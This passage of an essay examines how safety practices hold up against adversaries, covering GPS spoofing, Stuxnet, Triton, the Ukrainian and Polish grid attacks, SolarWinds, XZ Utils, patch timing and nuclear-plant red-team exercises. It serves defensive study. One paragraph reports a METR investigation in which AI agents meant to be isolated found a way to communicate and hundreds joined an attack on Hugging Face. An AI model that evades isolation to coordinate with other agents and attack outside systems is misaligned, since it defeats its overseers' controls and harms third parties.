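Interference can also come from friendly sources. Late on January 29, 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS, and the Coast Guard and its partners identified an American GPS test as the likely cause. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) shows the broadcast track of a large container ship whose speed briefly appeared to exceed 100 knots. The weather was clear, the worst errors lasted only minutes, and every ship reached port. But several ships were close together in a shipping lane, and their collision-avoidance broadcasts could have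 given one another false positions.

The best-documented case of a ship running aground because it followed a wrong position also involved no adversary. On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with about 1,500 people on board, grounded on a sandbank near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose within about an hour of leaving Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed alone, and the ship drifted off its route for more than 30 hours.

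The receiver showed that it had lost the satellites, but in small letters that nobody noticed. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning, and the two agreed because the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too. The ship's receiver for Loran, a ground-based radio system, was working correctly, but the officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed and did not compare the two positions. One officer saw a buoy on radar roughly where he expected one and assumed it was the right one. Another told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not.

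The board blamed the officers' reliance on automation, their training and the design of the equipment. A single comparison with Loran would probably have prevented the grounding, which is a strong argument for routine cross-checks even without an attacker. Spoofing makes them more necessary because a spoofed receiver doesn't display even the small warning letters that appeared in this case. Ship-tracking analysts suspected GPS interference when the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, but tracking data alone cannot show what the officers saw or checked.

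### Guided weapons in Ukraine

Russian jammers in Ukraine deliberately targeted the systems they disrupted, and the damage was much greater. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, he said, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the rate was 6 percent.

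The Washington Post, which had seen confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in May 2024 that the hit rate fell below 10 percent over a period of months and that Ukraine then stopped using the shell. That timeline differs somewhat from the six-week figure, and the percentages depend on where the gunners were firing, since Russia presumably put its best jammers near what it most wanted to protect. Still, the hit rate clearly fell. The rate from the first weeks was a poor guide to the second month because Russia was adapting its jamming faster than most armies can buy a replacement.

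Manufacturers responded at different speeds. JDAM, a Boeing kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, also lost accuracy within weeks of reaching Ukraine in 2023. According to the Post, the maker supplied a patch and Ukraine kept using the kit. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that let JDAM bombs home in on jammers. The ground-launched small diameter bomb, from Boeing and Saab, did so badly at first that Ukraine stopped using it. Reuters reported in March 2025 that an upgraded version was about to return, roughly a year after the first ones arrived.

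The workgroup expects civil receivers that use more frequencies and more satellite systems to gain only brief protection, because a spoofer can add them too by changing a few settings. Some military spoofers already jam the secure military signal so that receivers fall back to the civil one, which is easier to fake.

### What has worked, and what it costs

The aircraft over the North Sea landed safely because they had other ways to navigate and controllers who could see them on radar. Inertial systems and radio beacons are accurate enough for normal routes, and most airports still have approaches that do not need GPS. Aviation also kept two of the six conditions: pilots and controllers want the same outcome, and a crew can usually break off an approach and try again. Katola describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio, in Finland, that climbed away when interference disrupted its approach, changed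 runway and still landed on time. The *Gettysburg* had much less opportunity to break off and try again.

Crews start the workgroup's procedures about 45 minutes before they expect spoofing. They disconnect GPS from the navigation computer, set the clock to run on its own and agree on how they will respond to terrain warnings. They check the aircraft's position against beacons and its clock against a wristwatch. The workgroup also suggests a handheld GPS, but it can pick up the same false signal, so the pilot has to shield it from the horizon, where the spoofer is, while leaving it a view of the sky.

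Each of these measures has a drawback. Switching off terrain warnings in cruise prevents false alarms, but someone has to remember to switch them back on. Giving headings to lost aircraft adds to a controller's work just when many need help at once. Over the Atlantic, aircraft that have lost GPS need more space around them, so controllers may send them to lower altitudes, where they burn more fuel. In one oceanic sector, the share of traffic with GPS failures rose from 1 to 3 percent between January and June 2024. Some receivers took days or weeks to repair.

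Equipment makers can test their products at Jammertest, a week-long event each September in which Norwegian authorities launch hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks over the island of Andøya. The United Kingdom is building eLoran, a modern version of the ground-based system that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers left unused. RNTF expects it to cover the whole North Sea but knows of no concerted effort to get it reauthorized for aircraft. The number of older radio beacons is slowly falling, and the workgroup wants authorities to keep enough of them to navigate by, even though hardly anyone would need them on most days.

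## Incident reports on cyberattacks against plants, power grids and software suppliers

People who break into power grids and factories choose their targets, unlike the armed forces that jam satellite signals, which mostly aren't aiming at airliners. Several studied their target for months before doing any damage. Attackers usually want to reach the industrial control system, meaning the computers that open valves, run motors and switch power lines, and the screens operators use to monitor them. Governments and security companies have published accounts of the best-known attacks. The attackers got past safety practices in some of these attacks and exploited them in others.

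### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged it. The plant ran its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, in linked groups called cascades.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of the Stuxnet attack, an earlier one that raised the gas pressure and a later one that changed the centrifuges' speed. The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control-room screens showed a healthy plant and any alarm software had nothing to react to. The plant's own control program kept running on the same false readings. Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controllers,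 according to the security company Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, so engineers who inspected the controllers' program would not have found them.

The HRO habit of sensitivity to operations would have been little help at Natanz, because the people in the control room would have been watching recorded data. The instruments at Three Mile Island were confusing, but most of them still measured the plant's actual condition. At Natanz, a gauge that bypassed the controllers would have been harder to falsify, just as a pilot's wristwatch is unaffected by GPS spoofing because it keeps time independently.

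The staff at Natanz were also used to breakage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant?* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, who put ordinary failures at up to 10 percent a year, or as many as 900 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed. According to the institute, a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. A loss of 1,000 centrifuges would hardly have stood out over a full year, but if the plant lost that many in those three months, it lost them at more than four times the highest normal rate.

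Iran's engineers had coped with such unreliable machines by building a protection system that isolated a failing centrifuge while the rest of its cascade kept running. Langner concludes that the earlier version of Stuxnet attacked this system. He also infers from the code that the attackers deliberately kept the damage slow, so that the engineers would doubt their own competence and not look for sabotage. Nobody outside Iran has published what the operators saw or suspected, and the estimates of damage depend on inspectors' counts.

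### An attack on the emergency stop

Plants that handle dangerous materials usually have a second set of controllers, called a safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down if pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. Engineers keep it separate from the ordinary controls so that one fault does not disable both. Its role is similar to that of the deck hand who can stop flight operations.

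In August 2017, attackers put malicious software, now usually called Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's analysis, warned that such software could disable or change a plant's ability to fail safely. Losing that ability would not cause an explosion on its own, but the plant would have nothing left to prevent one if the attackers also disturbed the process or something broke by chance.

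The attack caused a shutdown, SecurityWeek reported, though the attackers probably did not intend one. The controllers have three processors that do the same work and compare results, which protects against the chance failure of one. FireEye, a security company that investigated, found that a failed check between the processors had triggered the shutdown. Redundancy designed for random faults had caught an attacker's mistake. It would have been less useful against an attacker who made no mistake and loaded the same working program onto all three processors.

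The plant had already missed one warning. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, told a security conference in 2019 that people had mistaken a similar shutdown in June 2017 for an equipment problem. They investigated it, as an HRO should, but they looked for a fault rather than an attack.

The controllers also had a physical safeguard, a key switch that blocks changes to their program, but somebody had left it in the position that allows changes. Leaving it there is convenient for engineers who make frequent changes, much as propping a door open with a waste basket is convenient for Norman's dedicated workers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) advised plants to remove and secure the key, and to set an alarm for whenever the switch allows changes. Removing the key is the stronger measure, because an attacker who controls the operators' screens may be able to suppress an alarm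 but cannot turn a physical switch remotely.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They stole employees' passwords and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (ICS-CERT, 2016), written by a US government team that interviewed the companies' staff, reports that the attacks began within 30 minutes of one another.

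The attackers also planned to obstruct repairs. They locked operators out of their workstations, erased computers and disabled the equipment that carried commands to the substations. They set the backup power in the buildings of at least one company to switch off, and they flooded a call center with thousands of calls. They deliberately combined a power cut, a dead control room and a jammed phone line, which planners ordinarily treat as separate failures that would rarely happen together.

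*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, found that the attackers had probably been inside the networks of three power companies for more than six months. The companies used different control software, and the attackers adjusted their methods to each. This was an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defense it faces.

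The crews switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. One company reported that its substations were disconnected for three hours, and SecurityWeek puts the longest outages at six. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 disconnected substations across all three companies but suspect the true number is higher. It must be if the first company's own count of 30 is right. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect as small for Ukraine as a whole but serious for the companies, which ICS-CERT found were still operating under constraints two months later.

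*Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, by the security company Dragos, objects to treating the quick recovery as a defensive success. It argues that power came back because the operators still knew how to run the grid by hand, as they would after a lightning strike. This is right about the cyber defenses, which had failed for months. But the recovery also shows the value of one HRO habit, because practice at recovering from ordinary faults helped against a deliberate one. The crews could drive to a substation and work equipment that did not depend on the stolen passwords. A company that has automated its substations and let most of its field crews go may not be able to do the same.

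A more ambitious attack a year later shut down a transmission substation serving Kyiv at 11:53 p.m. on December 17, 2016. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). *Industroyer*, an entry in the cyber incident collection of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated center, reports that the outage lasted about an hour and affected roughly a fifth of the city's electricity consumption.

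This time the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. The attempt failed and attracted little attention for two years. Dragos later argued that the attackers meant the blackout only as a first step. If the relays had been disabled, crews hurrying to reconnect the lines by hand, as they had in 2015, would have done so without working protection, which could have destroyed equipment and kept the power off for much longer.

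If this is correct, the attackers planned to exploit the crews' strength. The evidence for their intention is the software and the order in which it acted, so other readings are possible. Still, a utility would be wise to plan for such an attack. ICS-CERT had already advised companies to write contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. A crew following such a plan would check the relays before reconnecting a line, a step that a crew repairing storm damage might reasonably skip to save time.

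### Poland's borrowed trust

The best-documented attack on energy systems since then took place in Poland on December 29, 2025, during snow and severe cold. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. The attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record.

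At the large heat plant, the attackers had been active on and off since the spring. They did much of their early exploring during business hours and used the same remote-access tools as the staff, which made them hard to tell from employees. On the day of the attack, they distributed a program that destroys files. The antivirus software did not recognize it. Another security tool had placed decoy files on the computers, which no honest user has reason to change. When the program began to overwrite these files, the tool halted it, but by then the program had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly altered version, and the tool stopped that too, but they overwrote parts of at least one server's disks by another route.

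The first report left out a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The plant lost its steam turbine and water treatment at around seven that morning. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the staff reasonably assumed that one of them had made a mistake, and they reported the event for information only. They restored the equipment quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor power.

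CERT Polska, which knew about the other attacks, investigated anyway. It needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened, and published the result in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had reached the heat plant from a wind farm. The only connection between the two sites was a private mobile data network that the regional grid operator ran to communicate with such installations. People in the industry treated this network as closed to outsiders, but its settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. The attackers moved from the wind farm onto the network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password.

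The grid operator required installations to send their data over a restricted type of link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to attack the operator itself. This wind farm complied. But nobody had written a requirement for the part of the communications equipment that technicians use to manage it, and the attackers used that part. As in the accidents Perrow described, ordinary weaknesses in several organizations combined in a way that none of those organizations could see, but here somebody was searching for the combination.

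The attackers were in the plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m., and the staff began repairs at about 7:30. For more than two and a half hours, the staff were restoring machines that the attackers could have damaged again. Staff have no reason to delay repairs after a contractor's mistake, but after an attack it may be better to cut the intruder's connection first. A plant with 50,000 cold customers would need strong evidence of an intruder to accept that delay.

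Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a disaster. A senior minister said in January that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska calculated that even losing all 30 wind and solar installations would not have destabilized the national grid at the time. The minister may have been thinking of the large heat plant, and a local loss of heat or power is quite possible without a national collapse.

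AI developers have also mistaken separate environments for isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, describes a July 2026 test of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran in separate environments but shared an internal service that its makers had not designed to keep users apart.

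### Updates from a trusted source

While the attackers in Poland relied on a trusted connection, others have exploited customers' trust in a software supplier. SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells network-monitoring software. In early 2020, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence officers inserted hidden code into an update while the company was assembling it. SolarWinds then digitally signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

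A digital signature lets a customer confirm that an update comes from the supplier and that nobody has altered it on the way. Both were true here, but the check could not detect changes made before the supplier signed the update. Every customer also relied on the same signature, so their separate security departments did not provide thousands of independent checks.

The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies whose networks the intruders went on to exploit. That is about 0.6 percent of the 18,000 customers, so the attack success rate per customer depends heavily on whether success means installing the hidden code or getting further into the network. The intruders probably left the other customers alone deliberately, since each additional break-in gave someone another chance to notice. No one publicly reported the operation until December 2020. FireEye, itself a victim,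 began to unravel it after its staff questioned why an employee appeared to have registered a second phone for logging in.

The attack on XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool included in many Linux systems, relied on a person's reputation rather than a company's. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tool for years with little help. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner access to a great many servers.

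High-reliability organization (HRO) theory recommends deferring to expertise, and by 2024 Jia Tan had spent over two years becoming one of the people who knew the most about XZ Utils. An attacker willing to do the job well for that long can earn the authority that experts receive under this rule. Checking the quality of the attacker's past work will not help much, because that work is good.

Another HRO habit, preoccupation with failure, ended the attack. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who was testing a database, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on March 29, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux systems. The discovery was lucky, because Freund was not monitoring XZ Utils and a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay. We can't infer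 from it how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed.

### Testing slowly or patching quickly

Users who were slow to update did better in both of these cases. The XZ backdoor never reached the general releases of Linux distributions that test new versions for months first. Slow, tested change is also standard practice in dangerous industries, because an untried modification can cause an accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved.

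But waiting to install updates leaves known flaws open. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. In Poland, CERT Polska found that some of the wind and solar farms' internet-facing security devices had contained known flaws for long periods, but it could not establish whether the attackers had used them because logs were missing.

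A small model shows how the best delay depends on the opponent. Suppose an update has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, and that other users find and report faults at a steady rate, after *τ* days on average. Each day of waiting also adds a probability *q* that an attacker exploits the flaw the update would have fixed. If both outcomes are equally bad, the risk of waiting *d* days is roughly

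*L*(*d*) = *p* × e^(−*d*/*τ*) + *q* × *d*.

This is lowest when *d* = *τ* × ln(*p*/(*qτ*)), or at zero days if that is negative. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *τ* is five days (all numbers here are invented). If *q* is 1 in 100,000, the best delay is about 15 days. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the best delay falls to three and a half days, and at 1 in 5,000 or above, the organization should install the update immediately.

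The formula treats *q* and *τ* as fixed, but an adversary can change both. Publishing an update raises *q*, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. An attacker who planted the fault will try to make *τ* as long as possible. The SolarWinds code lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, and the public did not learn of it for about nine months, so a customer who waited 15 days would have gained nothing. The model also holds only if other customers install the update first and report any problems.

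The pressure to hurry has grown. The technology site Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, or over 300 a day. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but because that share has held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to around 1,400 this year. No organization uses all the affected software, but few know in advance which of their own flaws attackers will exploit. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

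Hurried fixes can cause failures of their own, and some people saw the outages of November 2026 as a sign of this. Within about a week, problems hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. In the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) list routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions among the apparent causes. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching, but no such link has been shown for the others. Microsoft cited, in part, a failure during a server upgrade, which may not have been a security fix. The government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them.

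An organization can reduce the conflict by installing an update on a few machines first and keeping a way to restore the old version. It can also lower *q* by isolating a machine from outside networks, so that the machine can safely wait longer for its update. ICS-CERT recommends both isolation and prompt patching. But the Polish heat plant's isolation was mostly nominal, so an owner who delays a patch because a machine is isolated should first test the isolation.

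Some of the most useful measures in Poland involved no such choice. Changing a default password needs little testing and would have blocked several of the attackers' steps. Many of the damaged controllers accepted corrupted software from the attackers. The manufacturer had added a check for genuine software in a later version, but owners had to turn it on, and none of those with a suitable device had. Turning it on might not have been enough, because the check had a flaw that the manufacturer didn't fix until a subsequent version.

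### Which attacks get into the record

The public can learn from an attack only if somebody notices it, recognizes it as an attack, keeps the evidence and agrees to publish. Failed attacks may be reported less often than successful ones, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. In an invented example, 10 of 100 attacks on plants stop production and 90 fail. If the public hears about nine of the successes and nine of the failures, the success rate appears to be 50 percent when it is really 10. Public reports can also understate the success rate, because they leave out spies who are never caught.

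The cases here nearly went unrecorded, at different stages. People mistook the first Triton shutdown for an equipment problem. At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff erased the controllers' logs when they reset the controllers to get the turbine running, and the attackers wrecked the device through which they had entered. CERT Polska could reconstruct the attackers' route partly because one router ran an old version of its software that kept event records through a reset, when a newer version would have deleted them.

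Victims also control much of what outsiders can read about an attack. ICS-CERT could not review the technical evidence from the Ukraine attack for itself and relied largely on interviews, although the interviewees' accounts agreed and SANS analysts separately saw some of the data. SANS and E-ISAC add that companies very rarely publish their internal logs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Early accounts can also be wrong about basic facts. In December 2017, SecurityWeek quoted a security company that thought Iran was probably behind Triton. Three years later, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute for it.

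CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which goes further than the European Union's current rules. Such reporting would have helped in Saudi Arabia and did help in Poland, but it would also produce many reports about worn-out parts and contractors' mistakes. SANS analysts were skeptical when Ukraine first blamed hackers in 2015 because, in their experience, companies with unreliable equipment often find unrelated malicious software and blame that.

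## Staged attacks and surveys of organizations

Incident reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and agreed to publish. A staged attack, in which a red team tries to get into a site or network with the owner's permission, avoids most of this problem. The red team can change its plan when it meets a defense, as a real attacker would. It records everything it did, including what the defenders missed, and can try again after repairs. Staged attacks lose some realism because the red team can't shoot guards or wipe a power company's computers.

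### Choosing the attacker

No nuclear plant can prepare for every possible attack, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, writes a design basis threat. It specifies how many attackers a plant must be able to stop, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and what help they might have from an insider. The details are secret. The NRC wrote the first version in the late 1970s, added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, and increased the number of attackers in April 2003. In 2007 it added the assumption that attackers could split into teams and come from several directions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

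GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the NRC made the 2003 revision:

1. NRC staff read intelligence on attacks around the world. They set aside weapons and methods that the existing description already covered, or that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group.
2. They judged whether the others might turn up at an American plant. They considered who had used each one, how often, how easy it was to obtain, whether the country was stable or at war, and how well guarded the target had been.
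3. They sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and state governments, and revised it while the comments came in.
4. The commissioners voted on the staff's recommendations.

The staff chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but thought a bigger group would probably be caught before it could attack. They also doubted that several cells would attack one plant together, the way four teams had worked together on September 11. The new threat description is classified, but Bunn wrote that the number of attackers in it was reportedly far smaller than those four teams of four or five.

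The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, objected to parts of the draft. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff then cut the vehicle bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped several weapons. The commissioners removed two more, although one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis, not from the industry's objections. GAO found no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop.

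The design basis threat must have some limit, since a power company cannot fight off an air force. Bunn calls setting it "inevitably a political process", because owners pay for whatever it includes and the public bears the risk of whatever it leaves out. A single secret document combines a judgment of what attackers could do with a judgment of what owners can afford to stop. An outsider who hears that a plant can defeat the design basis threat therefore cannot tell how far affordability has shaped the assessment of attackers.

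### Two weeks at a plant

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, which are mock battles between a plant's guards and a team of attackers. Federal law has required them at least once every three years since 2005. Under the procedure that NRC staff described in early 2026, inspectors spend the first week touring the site, studying its defense plan and playing out attacks on a tabletop. They then write scenarios aimed at the weak points, with help from members of US Special Operations Command.

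During a two-week gap, the mock attackers rehearse and the plant prepares the simulations. The plant may also challenge anything in the scenario that it considers unrealistic or outside the design basis threat. In the exercise week, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use blanks and lasers, while a second group of guards provides the plant's actual security.

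This is an adaptive attack, since the planners have studied the defense. The mock attackers probably know more about the defense than most real attackers do.

NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the 2025 results of staged attacks on 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility. The guards succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises. In one "marginal" exercise, the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. The other two were "ineffective", meaning the site failed to carry out its protective strategy. Three more exercises were cancelled because of bad weather or the government shutdown.

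There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025, with never more than two in a year. Counting only these, the attack success rate was 6 percent per exercise. With so few exercises, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent.

Plants used to do much worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47 percent) failed to stop the attackers, even though owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but he agrees that plants have improved a great deal. The 47 percent is a share of plants, while the 6 percent is a share of exercises. If the two failures in 2025 happened at different sites, 11 percent of the sites failed. Lyman's estimate that 5 to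 10 percent of plants still fail each year looks a little high, since there were no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024.

The strongest evidence that the exercises are useful comes from one site that GAO visited. Its defenses looked impressive, but attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had "shot" them first. Over the next six months the owner spent $37 million on improvements. It raised ground-level guard posts, demolished buildings that attackers could hide behind, and put more guards inside. The site passed a second inspection. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that exercises still reveal weaknesses not visible in a plant's written plans.

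### How an exercise differs from an attack

GAO's auditors watched three of these inspections and noticed several things that could help the guards:

- Advance notice. Plants learned the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead. NRC explains that this is for safety and logistics, including the need to arrange two sets of guards.
- Predictable timing. The attackers usually started soon after the agreed period began, and the inspections followed the same schedule of day and night attacks.
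- Leaked clues. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown guards which equipment the attackers would go for. At another, guards could see the attackers getting into position.
- Early endings. An exercise stopped once the guards had won, so a plant with strong outer defenses might never have to test its inner ones.
- Untrained referees. One site used volunteers with no background in security to follow the participants and judge what happened.

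The design basis threat, which specified a maximum number of attackers, caused another problem. At the site that later spent $37 million, guards left their outside posts once they had accounted for that many attackers, leaving a hole in the perimeter uncovered. They were right that no more attackers would come during the exercise, but a real group could have been larger.

Other distortions work against the guards. Police do not come to help, and pauses for safety can disrupt a defense. NRC staff also consider some tactics unfair to simulate, such as entering through narrow, unattended openings. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the 6 percent could be too low or too high even for the attackers the NRC has in mind. It also does not cover larger groups, and real attackers might choose the weakest plant, whereas the exercises test plants on a schedule.

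### The end of the scored exercise

The 2025 results may be among the last of their kind. In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposed to stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective. They also proposed letting plants write the scenarios, using targets, attack routes and attacker capabilities that the NRC selects, and subject to its approval. The commissioners accepted both changes in April, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They went beyond the staff's proposal by deciding that, after the cycle ending in 2028, inspectors will observe one exercise that the plant conducts.

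The staff's case against scores resembles the HRO rule that nobody suffers for revealing an error. They wrote that scores had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that without them plants could concentrate on finding and correcting weaknesses. Dropping scores is reasonable for training, but it removes the recorded outcome that made the exercises informative as tests. It also relies on a shared purpose that only partly exists, because a plant owner wants good security but also wants to avoid another $37 million bill.

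The staff acknowledged some of this, listing as drawbacks that scenario quality might vary, that oversight might appear less direct, and that plants might seem less accountable for fixing problems. They also wanted two exercises per inspection, since a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack, but the commissioners kept it at one. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered plant-run exercises as an option and that the industry had sought a similar arrangement before September 2001. The NRC's papers confirm the first point and show that the industry asked for such an arrangement again in 2025.

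The staff also plan to limit how many of the design basis threat's features a scenario can combine, using a scoring method the industry is developing. They argue that this keeps scenarios challenging but realistic. Real attackers have no such limit, though they have to find the people and equipment.

NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The agency says the rule would maintain protection against credible threats. UCS objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would let owners replace armed response forces with local police, who may arrive late and lack the training.

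### Red teams on computer networks

Inspections of how well American nuclear power plants follow the rules produced 61 security findings in 2025, 41 of which concerned cybersecurity. Red teams test networks more directly, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has published detailed accounts of several of their tests.

In the first, *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023), the target was a large critical infrastructure organization that had asked for the test. The team searched more than three million of the organization's internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it sent phishing emails to employees instead. These gave the team access to computers at two sites, and it spread from there. Multifactor authentication kept it out of one sensitive system. But the organization never detected the team, even when the team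 deliberately tried to provoke a response.

CISA's 2024 report describes a test attack on a federal agency that began in early 2023 without notice to the agency's defenders. CISA's team entered through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw and separately used email to get into the agency's Windows computers. It found an administrator's unprotected credentials, took control of the network and moved into a partner organization that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders noticed nothing for about five months. The team had told its contacts at the agency about the flaw early on, but the agency took over two weeks to install the patch. An unknown outsider also exploited the flaw. CISA then worked with the defenders to improve their monitoring.

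In the third case, which CISA published in November 2024, a technical control blocked the team's first attempt, made by email. The team then found a backdoor left over from an earlier security test. The defenders saw signs of the intrusion but did not act quickly enough. CISA also found that the organization's leaders had given low priority to a weakness their own security staff had identified. Deference to expertise, one of the five HRO habits, might have helped.

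These three cases can't be used to estimate how often organizations fail, because CISA chose which organizations to test and which results to publish. They do show that a network can be compromised without any recorded incidents. At the federal agency, an incident log would have shown no sign of the red team for five months while the team controlled the network.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by congressional auditors, reviewed the Pentagon's staged attacks on its own weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. Testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon system under development that they examined. In one case, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control within a day. One intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. On another system, operators did not suspect an attack when the testers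 caused a crash, because the system often crashed anyway. Airline crews reacted similarly after getting used to ignoring false "pull up" warnings.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, said in its annual report for 2018 that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and keep their access. But it judged that defenders were not improving faster than potential adversaries. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered cuts that left the office with about half its staff, which will probably reduce how much testing it can oversee.

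### The nuclear navy's rules for networks

The best-known attempt to use HRO habits against attackers also comes from the Pentagon. James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it with Christopher Kirchhoff and David Upton in *Cybersecurity's Human Factor* (2015), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. They argue that mistakes by users and administrators, such as missed patches and wrong settings, make most successful attacks possible. Their remedy is six principles from the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which has run reactors for decades without a reactor accident:

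- Integrity: people own up to mistakes at once.
- Depth of knowledge: they understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong.
- Procedural compliance: they follow the procedures, and ask before departing from them.
- Forceful backup: two people carry out any high-risk action, and even a junior can stop it.
- A questioning attitude: they investigate anything odd.
- Formality in communication: they give instructions in a set form and repeat them back.

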